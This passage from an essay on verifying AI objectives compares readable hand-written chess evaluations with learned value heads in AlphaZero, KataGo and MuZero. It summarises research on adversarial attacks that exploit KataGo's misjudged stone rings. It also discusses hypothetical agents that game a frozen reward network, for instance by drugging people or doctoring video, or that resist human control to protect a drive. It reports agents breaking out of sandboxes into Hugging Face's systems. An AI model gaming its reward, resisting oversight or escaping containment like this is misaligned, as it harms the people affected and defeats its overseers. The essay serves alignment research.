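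Unlike with the trained estimate, anyone can read the pawn counter and tell what it will return for a position that nobody has tried. A small evaluation in the style of the 2016 version of Stockfish, with invented weights, shows how far this readability extends. We apply it to the earlier example, in which White has captured the queen and exposed its own king. White has also lost a rook and a pawn.

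| Term | White minus Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queens | +1 | 9 | +9.0 |
| Rooks | −1 | 5 | −5.0 |
| Pawns | −1 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Pawns sheltering the king | −3 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | | | +1.5 |

If Black in fact has a winning attack, +1.5 is a bad score, and the table shows where it comes from. If we count at most three sheltering pawns for each king, White can lose at most 1.5 points by giving up its king's shelter, while winning a queen adds 9. The formula will therefore score winning a queen above keeping the shelter in every position where the two trade off and nothing else changes, including positions nobody has looked at.

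We can check a repair in the same way. If we raise the shelter weight to 4, losing all three pawns' protection lowers the score by 12 points, which is more than the queen is worth. The change also shifts the score of every other position by exactly 3.5 points for each extra sheltering pawn one side has. So we know before running the program that it will overvalue shelter in quiet endgames, where the king is in little danger.

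A trained value head in the same place in the program might return +0.6 for this position. We can print every parameter and every multiplication between the input planes and the output, but no line of the calculation is labelled "queen" or "shelter", and reading it does not give us a limit like the 1.5 points above. We can run the head on thousands of positions with exposed kings and measure how its output changes, which is good evidence about similar positions. If we then train it to lower the estimate, the training changes parameters that also affect other positions, and we can find out how their estimates changed only by testing them.

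The hand-written formula is readable, but a sum of separate terms cannot make the value of one feature depend on another. It adds 9 for the queen even if Black is about to give mate. A programmer can add a term for "queen captured while the king is under attack", but each such term makes the formula harder to understand. A value head can represent thousands of these dependencies, and a good evaluation of chess positions probably needs them. AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish is some evidence for this, though the two programs also differed in their search.

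Reading the formula does not reveal the program's next move either, because the search may compare thousands of positions before choosing. The simplest way to predict what each program will do in a single position is to run it. But the formula has the advantage that some general statements about the objective can be deduced from it without a test.

LeCun's intrinsic cost, much like this formula, is a weighted sum of separate terms. Engineers could write the term for battery charge as one readable line of code, but they could hardly do the same for the pain of nearby people. If they used a trained network for that term, freezing its parameters would make the term permanent but no more readable.

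### Byrnes on what the planner acts on

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes starts from this gap. He thinks LeCun's architecture could lead to controllable and even kind AI, and cites humans as evidence that some set of built-in drives can produce kindness. But nobody knows what code to put into the intrinsic cost to get this result, and LeCun's paper offers only a few phrases about it.

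Some of the drives LeCun mentions would work against human control. A capable agent penalized for low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can keep it from recharging, and one with a curiosity drive has a reason to avoid depending on people for new experiences. Byrnes argues that removing these drives would not solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for the agent to learn at all, and because many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create similar incentives. The objection applies even if the whole system follows the intrinsic cost perfectly.

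Byrnes has to guess how the social drives would be implemented. People might rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy and whether someone is in pain. Engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost. An agent might then score close to the maximum by strapping people to beds and keeping them on a heroin drip, while they deliriously thanked it.

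In this setup, two trained parts have to extrapolate. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike those that people rated, and the critic has to predict the frozen network's output for plans unlike anything the agent has done. Searching for a low-cost plan makes both problems worse, because the search favors plans that the trained parts wrongly score as good. Byrnes imagines an agent that edits films of happy people and finds that changing the texture in a certain way raises the frozen network's score far above what any real scene would get.

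The more plans a planner compares, the more its critic tends to overrate the one that looks best. Suppose the plans are all equally good and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed. The best-looking of 10 plans is then overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 by about 3.2. This effect is limited in chess because a position has only a few dozen legal moves and AlphaZero averages over many leaves. Byrnes worries about agents that choose from a much larger space of plans, including ones that involve new technology.

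The critic also matters because the planner can only look a limited time ahead. Suppose a delivery robot's world model predicts the next ten seconds. Route A has an intrinsic cost of 1 during those seconds, and the critic predicts a cost of 2 afterwards. The corresponding costs for route B are 2 and 3, so the planner picks A, with a total of 3 against 5. If A in fact leads to a ramp on which the robot tips over, at a cost of 20, the intrinsic cost module will measure that correctly, but only when the robot is on the ramp. The planner chose the wrong route because it relied on the critic's prediction, even though the intrinsic cost the engineers fixed was correct throughout.

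We also cannot find such an error by comparing the two modules at the moment of choice. The intrinsic cost measures the present state and the critic predicts the future, so their values should differ even when the critic is right. We can check the critic only once we know what happens later.

In the architecture LeCun describes, fixed cost terms can also lose their intended effect in other ways. The intrinsic cost takes input from the perception module and the world model, both of which can learn. If a term reads one number in the state representation as a temperature, and further training changes what that number represents, the agent will start avoiding something else even though the term hasn't changed. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$, so it could reduce a fixed term's weight to almost zero. LeCun also allows the agent to act directly from its policy module, a reactive mode that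 uses neither the world model nor the cost. Engineers could fix these problems, for instance by connecting a temperature sensor directly to the cost module or setting a minimum for some weights, but each measure gives up some of the flexibility LeCun wants.

AlphaZero poses a much easier version of Byrnes's problem. The rule that determines a game's result is exact, complete and a few lines long, and no trained network is needed to recognize a win. Only the critic's extrapolation is left to verify. If that turns out to be hard, a robot with a learned term for human suffering should be even harder to verify.

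### Retraining the critic and adding fixed constraints

LeCun argues that experience corrects the critic's errors. When a game shows that the value function was wrong about a move, the outcome indicates whether "it was overestimating or underestimating", as he puts it in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika. In his 2022 design, this correction continues after training because the agent stores new states and costs after every action. The version of AlphaZero that plays a match no longer learns, so LeCun's agent has an advantage in this respect.

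The agent can also learn from states it has only imagined. If the world model is good enough to predict the fall from the ramp, the intrinsic cost can score the imagined fall, and the critic can learn from it without any damage. This is a serious answer to the worry that some mistakes are too harmful to learn from. But learning then depends much more on the world model, which has to be accurate in exactly the unusual situations where the critic is not. AlphaZero doesn't have this problem because it has the exact rules.

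Byrnes doubts that retraining would be enough to fix these failures, even if engineers can reproduce them, because making networks robust against inputs chosen to fool them is an unsolved problem. Continued training also makes the critic harder to check. After a researcher has tested it on a million situations, another week of training may improve it on average while making it worse at something the researcher had approved.

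LeCun's other answer is fixed constraints. In August 2025, he described his approach as hardwiring AI systems so they can only act towards the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails", according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. He considers submission to humans and empathy the essential guardrails and would add many simpler ones. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives the examples of not running people over and not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife. AMI Labs likewise says its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails", in a statement that Conffab's *AMI Labs real world real intelligence* reproduces.

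Such a constraint can override a mistaken critic if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. Suppose the other costs of any two plans, including the critic's estimates, differ by at most 50. A penalty of 100 then rules out every plan that the cost module flags, as long as at least one unflagged plan exists, and critic errors within that range don't change this. AlphaZero's ban on illegal moves is a stricter constraint of the same kind, because it holds whatever the value head returns.

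We could add another rule, such as never moving the queen to a square where the opponent can immediately capture it. Checking this requires only the rules of chess, so we could be certain that the program follows it in every position (with an exception for positions that leave no other legal move). The program would lose some games it could have won, because queen sacrifices sometimes win. A rule against exposing the king to a dangerous attack would be more useful, but somebody has to define "dangerous", and the best available way to judge that is a trained evaluation.

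The guardrails LeCun lists differ in the same way. A speed limit on a robot's arm is easy to enforce. Keeping the arm still near people depends on a trained perception module to detect them, and empathy depends on a trained judgement of how they feel.

LeCun still regards failures of current systems as ordinary engineering mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun told Fortune such incidents were "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Better sandboxes are fixed constraints that can be enforced. But if he is right that the agents did what people had asked, adding a separate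 objective module would not have stopped them, even if they obeyed it perfectly, unless someone had also written a better objective.

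## How far search corrects a wrong value estimate

Branwen's argument that AlphaZero pursues the game result depends on the claim that enough search makes the value head's mistakes irrelevant. Kocsis and Szepesvári gave this claim a theoretical basis in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), where they introduced UCT, an early form of MCTS, and proved that it finds the best move if it runs for long enough.

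In each position, UCT selects the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + 2C_p\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $C_p$ is a constant. The second term does the same job as AlphaZero's exploration term. If the search leaves a move alone, $N(s,a)$ stays the same while $\ln N(s)$ keeps growing, so the move's score eventually overtakes the others and it gets another visit. No move drops out for good.

The proof starts at the end of the game and works backward. One move before the end, choosing a move is like choosing among slot machines with fixed average payouts, a problem for which mathematicians already had a good strategy. One move earlier, the average payouts drift because the search below is still finding better replies. Kocsis and Szepesvári show that this drift shrinks fast enough for the same strategy to work. Repeating this step up to the root shows that, in a game of bounded length,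 the probability of choosing a wrong move goes to zero as the number of simulations goes to infinity.

AlphaZero's selection formula replaces the logarithm with a square root and multiplies it by the prior, so the theorem does not directly apply. The mechanism is the same, though, because the exploration term of a neglected move still grows without limit unless its prior is zero. *POLY-HOOT*, a later paper on a tree search for continuous spaces, proves that that search's value estimate also comes arbitrarily close to the optimal value.

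The guarantee is of little use for a search of practical length. After $t$ simulations, the bound on the probability of a wrong move is

$$C\,t^{-\frac{\rho}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta}{36}\right)^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best move and the second best on a scale from 0 to 1, and $C$ and $\rho$ are constants. With $\rho = 1$ and a gap of 0.1, the exponent is about −0.000004, so halving the bound takes $2^{259{,}200}$ times as many simulations.

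UCT does far better than this in practice. In experiments on small artificial games, Kocsis and Szepesvári found that the number of simulations UCT needed grew roughly as $B^{D/2}$, where $B$ is the number of moves in each position and $D$ is the length of the game. Alpha-beta search needs about as many. That is still far too many for chess, where about 35 legal moves per position and a game of 80 plies give $35^{40}$, or about $10^{62}$. The type of game also matters. In 2010, before programs used learned value heads in this way, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman noted, in an abstract that the Chess Programming Wiki quotes, that UCT had overtaken minimax search in Go but not in chess.

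### What a finite search guarantees

A search that stops early scores most of its leaves with the value head. Suppose each estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the position's true value, which is the result under perfect play. Suppose also, for now, that the search uses minimax instead of averaging.

Taking a maximum cannot enlarge the error. The move with the highest estimate has a true value at most $\varepsilon$ below that estimate, so the highest true value is at most $\varepsilon$ below the highest estimate. Swapping truth and estimate gives the other direction:

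$$\left|\max_i \hat v_i - \max_i v_i\right| \le \max_i \left|\hat v_i - v_i\right| \le \varepsilon$$

The same holds for a minimum. Applying this at every level from the leaves up shows that the value at the root is also within $\varepsilon$ of its true value.

The chosen move can cost twice as much, because the search may overrate it by $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best move by $\varepsilon$:

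$$v(\text{chosen}) \ge \hat v(\text{chosen}) - \varepsilon \ge \hat v(\text{best}) - \varepsilon \ge v(\text{best}) - 2\varepsilon$$

For example, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.2 and let the true values of moves A and B be 0 and 0.38. If the search estimates A at 0.20 and B at 0.18, it picks A and loses 0.38 in value.

Depth does not appear in either bound. If leaf values are wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, a search that looks twenty plies ahead has the same guarantee as one that looks two plies ahead. Deeper search usually helps because positions later in a line are often easier to judge, but that depends on the value head, not the search. Only reaching terminal positions removes error regardless of the value head. To prove a forced mate in three, the tree needs one move for the attacker at each turn and every reply for the defender. With 35 legal replies each time, that makes up to 35² = 1,225 final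 positions. Once the search has reached all of them, the value head's estimates no longer matter.

AlphaZero's averaging adds a second error because the average includes visits to bad moves. This error shrinks only as the search concentrates on good moves. Averaging reduces errors that vary from leaf to leaf, but it can't cancel an error that all the leaves share. If the value network misjudges a group of stones the same way in every leaf below a move, the average will contain that error too.

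In many reinforcement learning tasks, a discount shrinks the effect of errors deep in the search. The program multiplies a reward that arrives $d$ steps in the future by $\gamma^d$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so an error of $\varepsilon$ at depth $d$ changes the root value by at most $\gamma^d\varepsilon$. At 20 steps, this bound is 12% of $\varepsilon$ if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 82% if $\gamma$ is 0.99. Kocsis and Szepesvári extend their theorem to discounted tasks by cutting the search off at a depth beyond which rewards have little effect. AlphaZero has no discount, so a win in 100 moves counts as much as a win in three. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$, a win 80 plies away would be worth 0.0002, and the search could hardly distinguish it from a draw.

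The bounds also use the largest error among the leaves, while training reduces the average squared error on positions from self-play. A value head that is wrong by 2, the whole width of the scale, on one position in a million adds only 0.000004 to its average squared error. In Go, the usual scoring includes a half point that rules out draws, so the true value of every position is +1 or −1. If the head's error were always less than 1, its estimates would always have the correct sign, and a minimax search would never turn a won game into a lost one. But if the head gives a lost position a value near +1 at a leaf that affects the search result, $\varepsilon$ is close to 2. The bound of $2\varepsilon$ is then larger than the difference between a win and a loss, so it rules nothing out.

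### How far the simulations reach

With 35 legal moves per position, two plies of chess lead to 1,225 positions, more than a search of 800 simulations can visit. The table gives the depth in plies that a search could cover if it spread its simulations evenly, taking 250 legal moves as typical for Go.

| Simulations | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 65,536 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 million | 4.5 | 2.9 |
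| 1 billion | 5.8 | 3.8 |

AlphaZero's search goes much deeper than this because it concentrates on a few lines. But the network's outputs determine which lines those are, so a mistake in the network can also keep the search from reaching the positions that would expose the mistake.

The earlier example of the queen capture that allows a forced mate shows how much this matters. Suppose the mate consists of a Black move, any White reply and a second Black move. If there are 35 legal moves in each position and the priors are equal, the search needs about 35³, or 43,000, simulations through the capture to find the mate against every reply. If the right Black moves are checks with a prior of one third each, and White has only two legal replies, about 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 simulations are enough.

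Even after the search finds the mate, the old estimates stay in the average. In that example, the capture's mean value doesn't fall below the quiet move's until more than 31% of the simulations through the capture have reached the mate. If 10,000 simulations went through the capture before the search found the mate, about 4,500 more have to reach it, and the quiet move still has to overtake the capture in visits.

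### KataGo's estimate for circular groups

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a mistake of this kind in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo trains by self-play and combines a policy head, a value head and MCTS much as AlphaZero does. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

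With 4,096 simulations ("visits") per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo forms a large ring of connected stones and does not detect that the ring is in danger until the attacker captures it.

In these games, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. On AlphaZero's scale, 99% is +0.98. Once the ring can't escape and the game is lost, the true value is −1, so the estimate is wrong by almost the full width of the scale.

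Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on a position with a ring and on one where changing a single stone breaks the ring. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. This shows where the network begins to process the two positions differently. It doesn't show that the network contains an accurate estimate of the result that the value head doesn't use. Such an estimate would have been a sign of a different goal, and without that evidence, a false belief about rings remains the simpler description.

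An earlier attacker exploited another mistake by getting KataGo, when it played without search, to pass too early. The attacker then passed as well, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. After KataGo's last move in 250 such games, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, although it won only 1.2% of them. The attacker's own value head gave the attacker a 98.6% chance, close to the actual 98.8%, so a value head can learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's did not because the positions are so unlike those it reached in self-play.

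### What more search changed

Once KataGo used just 32 visits per move, this attacker could no longer exploit its passing mistake. This is probably because two consecutive passes end the game, so the search only has to look at KataGo's pass and the attacker's reply to reach a terminal position, which the rules score as a loss for KataGo. MuZero's search has no such positions to rely on.

For the rings, more search helped much less:

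| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by a little over ten percentage points. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The win rate might fall because KataGo judges rings better when it searches more, or just because it forms fewer of them. To separate these explanations, a Go expert on the team picked ten positions from lost games, each KataGo's last chance to win. Search clearly corrected the estimate in most of these positions. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but it chose a winning move in five with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

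These ten positions came from games against an earlier version of the attacker, which had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The final version trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

One reason is that the danger from the final attacker lies further ahead. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance in 25 games from the earlier set, and 8.4 moves after it in 25 games that KataGo lost with 10 million visits. Until a line reaches the capture, every leaf contains the same ring and the value head overrates all of them, so neither depth nor averaging removes the error. Low priors for the capturing moves may delay the discovery further. A commenter under *Beyond the Board*,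 a post about later attacks on KataGo, similarly suspects that the collapse comes a few moves too late for the network to recognize it in a single evaluation, and that the search gives the relevant moves so little weight that it rarely reaches the collapse.

### Training the mistake away

Branwen's second argument was that training continues to correct the value head. KataGo's developer tested this from December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with endangered rings, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning.

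In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against the corrected networks. They also ran nine rounds of their own training, starting from the 2022 network. In each round, KataGo's network learned to beat the current attacker, and then the attacker learned to beat the new network. The table shows how often the last attacker trained against each network won.

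| Network | KataGo with 4,096 visits | KataGo with 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 59% | 42% |

All of these attackers still win by capturing a ring. After KataGo's training included positions from the first-row attacker's games, that attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. But a new attacker, trained with 9% as much computation as the May 2024 network, found larger, oblong rings that the network misjudged. This attacker also did better than its predecessor against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, so the higher figures in the second row don't mean that the newer network is worse.

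Tseng and colleagues note that a human amateur can defend against all the variants in the same way, by capturing the attacker's small group inside the ring in time. KataGo's network seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule. The nine rounds of training probably also weakened its ordinary play, since the 2022 network they started from won 66% of its games against the one they produced, at 4,096 visits.

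KataGo's developer had suggested that the design of its network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board, and it may have learned a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that the program reached the level of top human players, but at 65,536 visits it lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it. In a reply to Branwen in the comments under *Beyond the Board*, the developer confirms that this is still the weakness with circular groups.

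*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games against the original attacker, its mean squared error on circular patterns was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for a purely convolutional network, and the probability of a successful attack fell from 70% to 24%. That is a large improvement, but if the error refers to value estimates between −1 and +1, a network that always output 0 would have a lower error of 1. Both networks were small and had learned from human games. Nobody trained a new attacker against the better network, the test that KataGo's corrected networks failed.

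More search did correct some mistakes. One of the new attackers beat the network from the nine rounds in 81% of games when the network used 512 visits, but in only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues judge how well search corrects a mistake by comparing how much extra search a program needs to beat an attacker with how much it needs to beat a copy of itself that searches a fixed amount. Every corrected network needed more search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat its own copy. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo began to release in May 2024.

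*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports a related failure in an AlphaZero-style network that guides two programs for proving whether a group can survive. In one problem, Black must let White capture some of its stones to save the rest. The programs proved that Black can do this, but in one position the network gave White a value of +0.99, and after the next move it gave Black −0.61. The study suggests that such patterns may be too rare in the training data. The faster program still solved the problem after examining 46,557 positions, so a search that can reach a proof can succeed despite a bad estimate.

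*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) studied the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that played each other about evenly differed by 28 points against an opponent that learned to exploit them. The study ran this test only once per agent, so the exact difference is uncertain.

### A gap in knowledge or a limit of testing

All this could be an ordinary gap in KataGo's knowledge, left because its value head was trained on too few rings. The attackers' value heads learned to judge the positions that KataGo's got wrong, and a small share of extra training games was enough to stop each known attacker. Attacks on the corrected networks also took more computation for each percentage point of win rate. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much computation to be practical. Tseng and colleagues think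 that training on a large enough collection of attacks might suffice, and they recommend developing more efficient ways to find them.

I would not dismiss this account, but it describes each mistake only after someone has found it. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many players, including professionals, used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its mistake about rings of stones before they did. KataGo had not corrected the mistake either, despite playing an enormous number of games against itself.

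Ordinary testing can miss such a mistake. Suppose a tester draws a million positions at random from self-play and finds no gross error. The tester can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in a million such positions contain one. This is strong evidence about games that resemble self-play. But an opponent looking for errors deliberately seeks out bad positions and needs to reach only one per game, as the attackers did in most of their games.

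Average accuracy predicts very well how KataGo does against opponents who play normally, and more search makes even the attackers less successful. But verification requires predictions about situations that nobody has tested, and neither KataGo's record against strong players nor its error on self-play positions would have predicted its losses to the attackers.

The dispute between Turner and Branwen depends more on how many simulations are run than on what search would choose with unlimited simulations. Branwen is right that search pushes the choice towards what the rules reward, and the passing mistake disappeared after a few dozen visits. Turner's description is more useful for the five positions that a billion visits did not solve, because KataGo's mistaken estimate of the ring would decide the move in any match it could realistically play.

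## What changes in MuZero, which also learns the rules and the rewards

KataGo stopped making its passing mistake once its search looked two passes ahead, because two passes end the game and the rules then supply the score. Like AlphaZero, MuZero chooses moves with a tree search that uses a policy head and a value head. But it searches inside a model of the game that it has learned from its own play, so its search never gets a score from the rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero for problems where no exact simulator is available, and tested it on chess, shogi, Go and 57 Atari 2600 video games.

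### One imagined step

The model consists of three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad\quad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad\quad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns the observations $o_1,\dots,o_t$ into a latent state $s^0$, a vector that represents the current situation. In chess the observations are the last 100 board positions, and in Atari they are the last 32 screen images and actions. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a candidate action $a^k$. It outputs the next latent state and, through the reward head, a prediction $r^k$ of the immediate reward. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and computes the priors $\mathbf{p}^k$ with its policy head and the value estimate $v^k$ with its value head.

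Suppose White is considering capturing a queen. MuZero encodes the current position as $s^0$. To look one move ahead, it feeds $s^0$ and the capture into $g$, which returns $s^1$. From $s^1$, $f$ computes priors for Black's replies and an estimate of the result. A later simulation feeds $s^1$ and one of those replies into $g$ to get $s^2$. Each of these states is a list of numbers, where AlphaZero would have a chess position, and MuZero's training doesn't require that a board can be reconstructed from those numbers.

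MuZero gets a list of legal moves only at the root of the search tree. Further down, the search can try illegal moves, such as placing a Go stone on an occupied point. Schrittwieser and colleagues accept this because illegal moves never occur in the training games, so the policy head quickly learns to give them almost no probability.

### The end of the game inside the tree

When AlphaZero's search reaches checkmate, it stops and uses the result given by the rules. MuZero's search scores a finished game with the value head, like any other leaf, and can go on adding moves after the game is over. To teach the network to keep predicting the same result for those extra moves, Schrittwieser and colleagues treat the end of a game during training as a state that no further action can change.

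The earlier formula for a move's value in the search therefore loses a term, because the weight of the rules, $m/N$ in AlphaZero, is always zero in MuZero. Even if the search tree contained the whole game, as in Branwen's argument, the score at the end of every line would be learned. The real result affects MuZero only through training, so Turner's description of what the program pursues fits MuZero however many simulations it runs.

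In practice the difference may be small, because every training game ends and the value head is trained on many finished games. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* using Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins. They took 500 games from the end of training, ran the dynamics function from the opening position to the end of each game, then continued for another 100 moves. The value head's estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end. In one search tree in the paper, White completes five in a row after Black has already won, and the estimate still favors Black.

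That is reassuring about ordinary finished games, the only kind tested. If a MuZero-style program made KataGo's passing mistake, looking two passes ahead would help only if the program's value head scored the finished game correctly, whereas the rules guaranteed a correct score for KataGo.

### What the training compares

To train the model, the program takes a stretch of a game it has played, encodes the first position with $h$, and applies $g$ five times with the actions that it really took. At each step it compares the outputs with what happened in the game:

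$$l = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\,l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k)\Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is the actual reward, $z$ the target for the value head, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ the search probabilities. The losses $l^r$, $l^v$ and $l^p$ measure the errors in reward, value and policy. Gradient descent adjusts $h$, $g$ and $f$ together to reduce the total loss, which has no term comparing a latent state with anything.

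In board games, $z$ is the final result and $l^v$ is the squared error, as in AlphaZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues leave out the reward loss because these games have no rewards before the end. When MuZero plays chess, it therefore has no trained reward head, and its value head is the only part of the search that carries information about winning.

Atari games give points along the way and can last half an hour. Here the target combines ten real rewards with an estimate from the program's own search:

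$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{9} u_{t+10} + \gamma^{10}\,\nu_{t+10}$$

The discount $\gamma$ is 0.997, and $\nu_{t+10}$ is the search's value estimate for the root ten steps later. Suppose an agent earns one point at every step in a game that never ends. The true value is then 1/(1 − 0.997), or about 333 points. The ten real rewards contribute 9.9 points to the target, and the search's estimate contributes the other 323. If that estimate is 33.3 points too high, the target is still 32.3 points too high. A value head that fitted such targets perfectly would need about 23 rounds of training to halve its error. In board games the target contains no such estimate, so the value head learns directly from game results.

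In Atari, the search adds the predicted rewards along a path to the predicted value of the leaf, discounting both by a factor of 0.997 per step. If the reward head predicts 0, 1 and 0 points for three imagined steps and the value head gives 20 for the state after them, the path is worth 0.997 × 1 + 0.997³ × 20 = 20.8 points. MuZero has no counterpart to the fixed cost in LeCun's design, because the search uses the reward head's predictions of the score, not the game's real score counter.

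| What the program needs | AlphaZero | MuZero in board games | MuZero in Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position after a move | Rules | Dynamics function | Dynamics function |
| Score of a finished game in the tree | Rules | Value head | Value head |
| Score of any other leaf | Value head | Value head | Value head |
| Points won along the way | None | None | Reward head |
| Training target for the value head | Game result | Game result | Ten real rewards plus the search's estimate |

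### Models that only have to get the values right

A model that predicts every pixel of a video game spends most of its capacity on things that don't affect the score. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of what a model may leave out. They consider policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state, and functions $v$ that assign a number to each state. For each policy and function, a model yields the number

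$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\,v(s')\,\right]$$

which is the expected reward for the policy's action $a$ in state $s$ plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they yield the same number in every state for every policy and function in the set. They can disagree about everything else.

The larger the set, the fewer models qualify. If the rewards are known, the models that qualify for $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions have at most $|S|\,(|S||A| - mk)$ dimensions, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, a model has 180 free numbers before we require anything of it. With two policies, five functions leave at most 100 dimensions, and ten functions leave only the true model.

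A second paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), uses a weaker requirement: the model only has to give each policy the same long-run value as the real environment. Many models can meet this requirement even for all policies at once, and the best policy in any of those models is also the best in the real environment. The paper argues that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training minimizes an upper bound on the model's error by this standard.

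The guarantee requires the model to be accurate for every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always takes the same action in the same state. A world with 10 states and 2 actions has 1,024 of these. If the model is accurate for all of them except the best one, planning with the model can produce a worse policy.

A small game shows how this can happen. From a start room, the player goes left into a corridor or right into a hall. The hall gives 2 points. In the corridor, the player can walk on for 1 point or pull a lever, which costs 10 points. Some training games begin in the corridor. The agent has used three policies in training:

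| Policy | Points from the start room | Points from the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Go right; in the corridor, walk on | 2 | 1 |
| Go right; in the corridor, pull the lever | 2 | −10 |
| Go left; in the corridor, walk on | 1 | 1 |

Model A describes the game correctly. Model B has two latent states for the corridor. It computes one when the player is actually in the corridor and the other when it simulates going left from the start room. In the simulated corridor, walking on gives 1 point, but pulling the lever gives 5. Both models reproduce all six numbers in the table. They differ only on the fourth policy, going left and then pulling the lever, which is worth −10 points in model A and +5 in model B.

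A planner that uses model B goes left. The model's training covered each of these actions, including the lever and its penalty, but never this combination. MuZero limits the damage here by searching again after every real move. Once the player is in the corridor, MuZero encodes the new observation, and the new search predicts the lever's 10-point penalty. The player walks on and gets 1 point instead of a possible 2. If the door on the left locked behind the player and led only to the lever, searching again would come too late to avoid the penalty.

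### Imagined states that drift from observed ones

MuZero sometimes has different latent states for the same situation, depending on whether it encodes an observation or predicts the state from an earlier one. De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained it on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up the hill. They limited the latent state to four numbers so that they could plot it, then traced one successful run in two ways. For one path they encoded every real observation with $h$, and for the other they encoded only the first observation and applied $g$ from there. The paths should have coincided, but the predicted one ran through a different region of the latent space. They found this repeatedly, and attribute it to the lack of a loss term that keeps the two paths together.

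They then added such a term, the squared distance between the imagined latent state and the encoded observation. With this term, MuZero learned MountainCar faster but did no better at Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

The model's predictions can stay accurate despite drift. De Vries and colleagues also tested their MountainCar agents with a real observation only every so many steps, leaving them to rely on $g$ in between. All versions still solved the task with one observation every 10 steps, and one version trained with the added term solved it with one every 200, though each result comes from a single run. But drift makes the latent states harder to interpret, because a method that correctly reads the car's position from encoded observations could misread it from the states $g$ produces.

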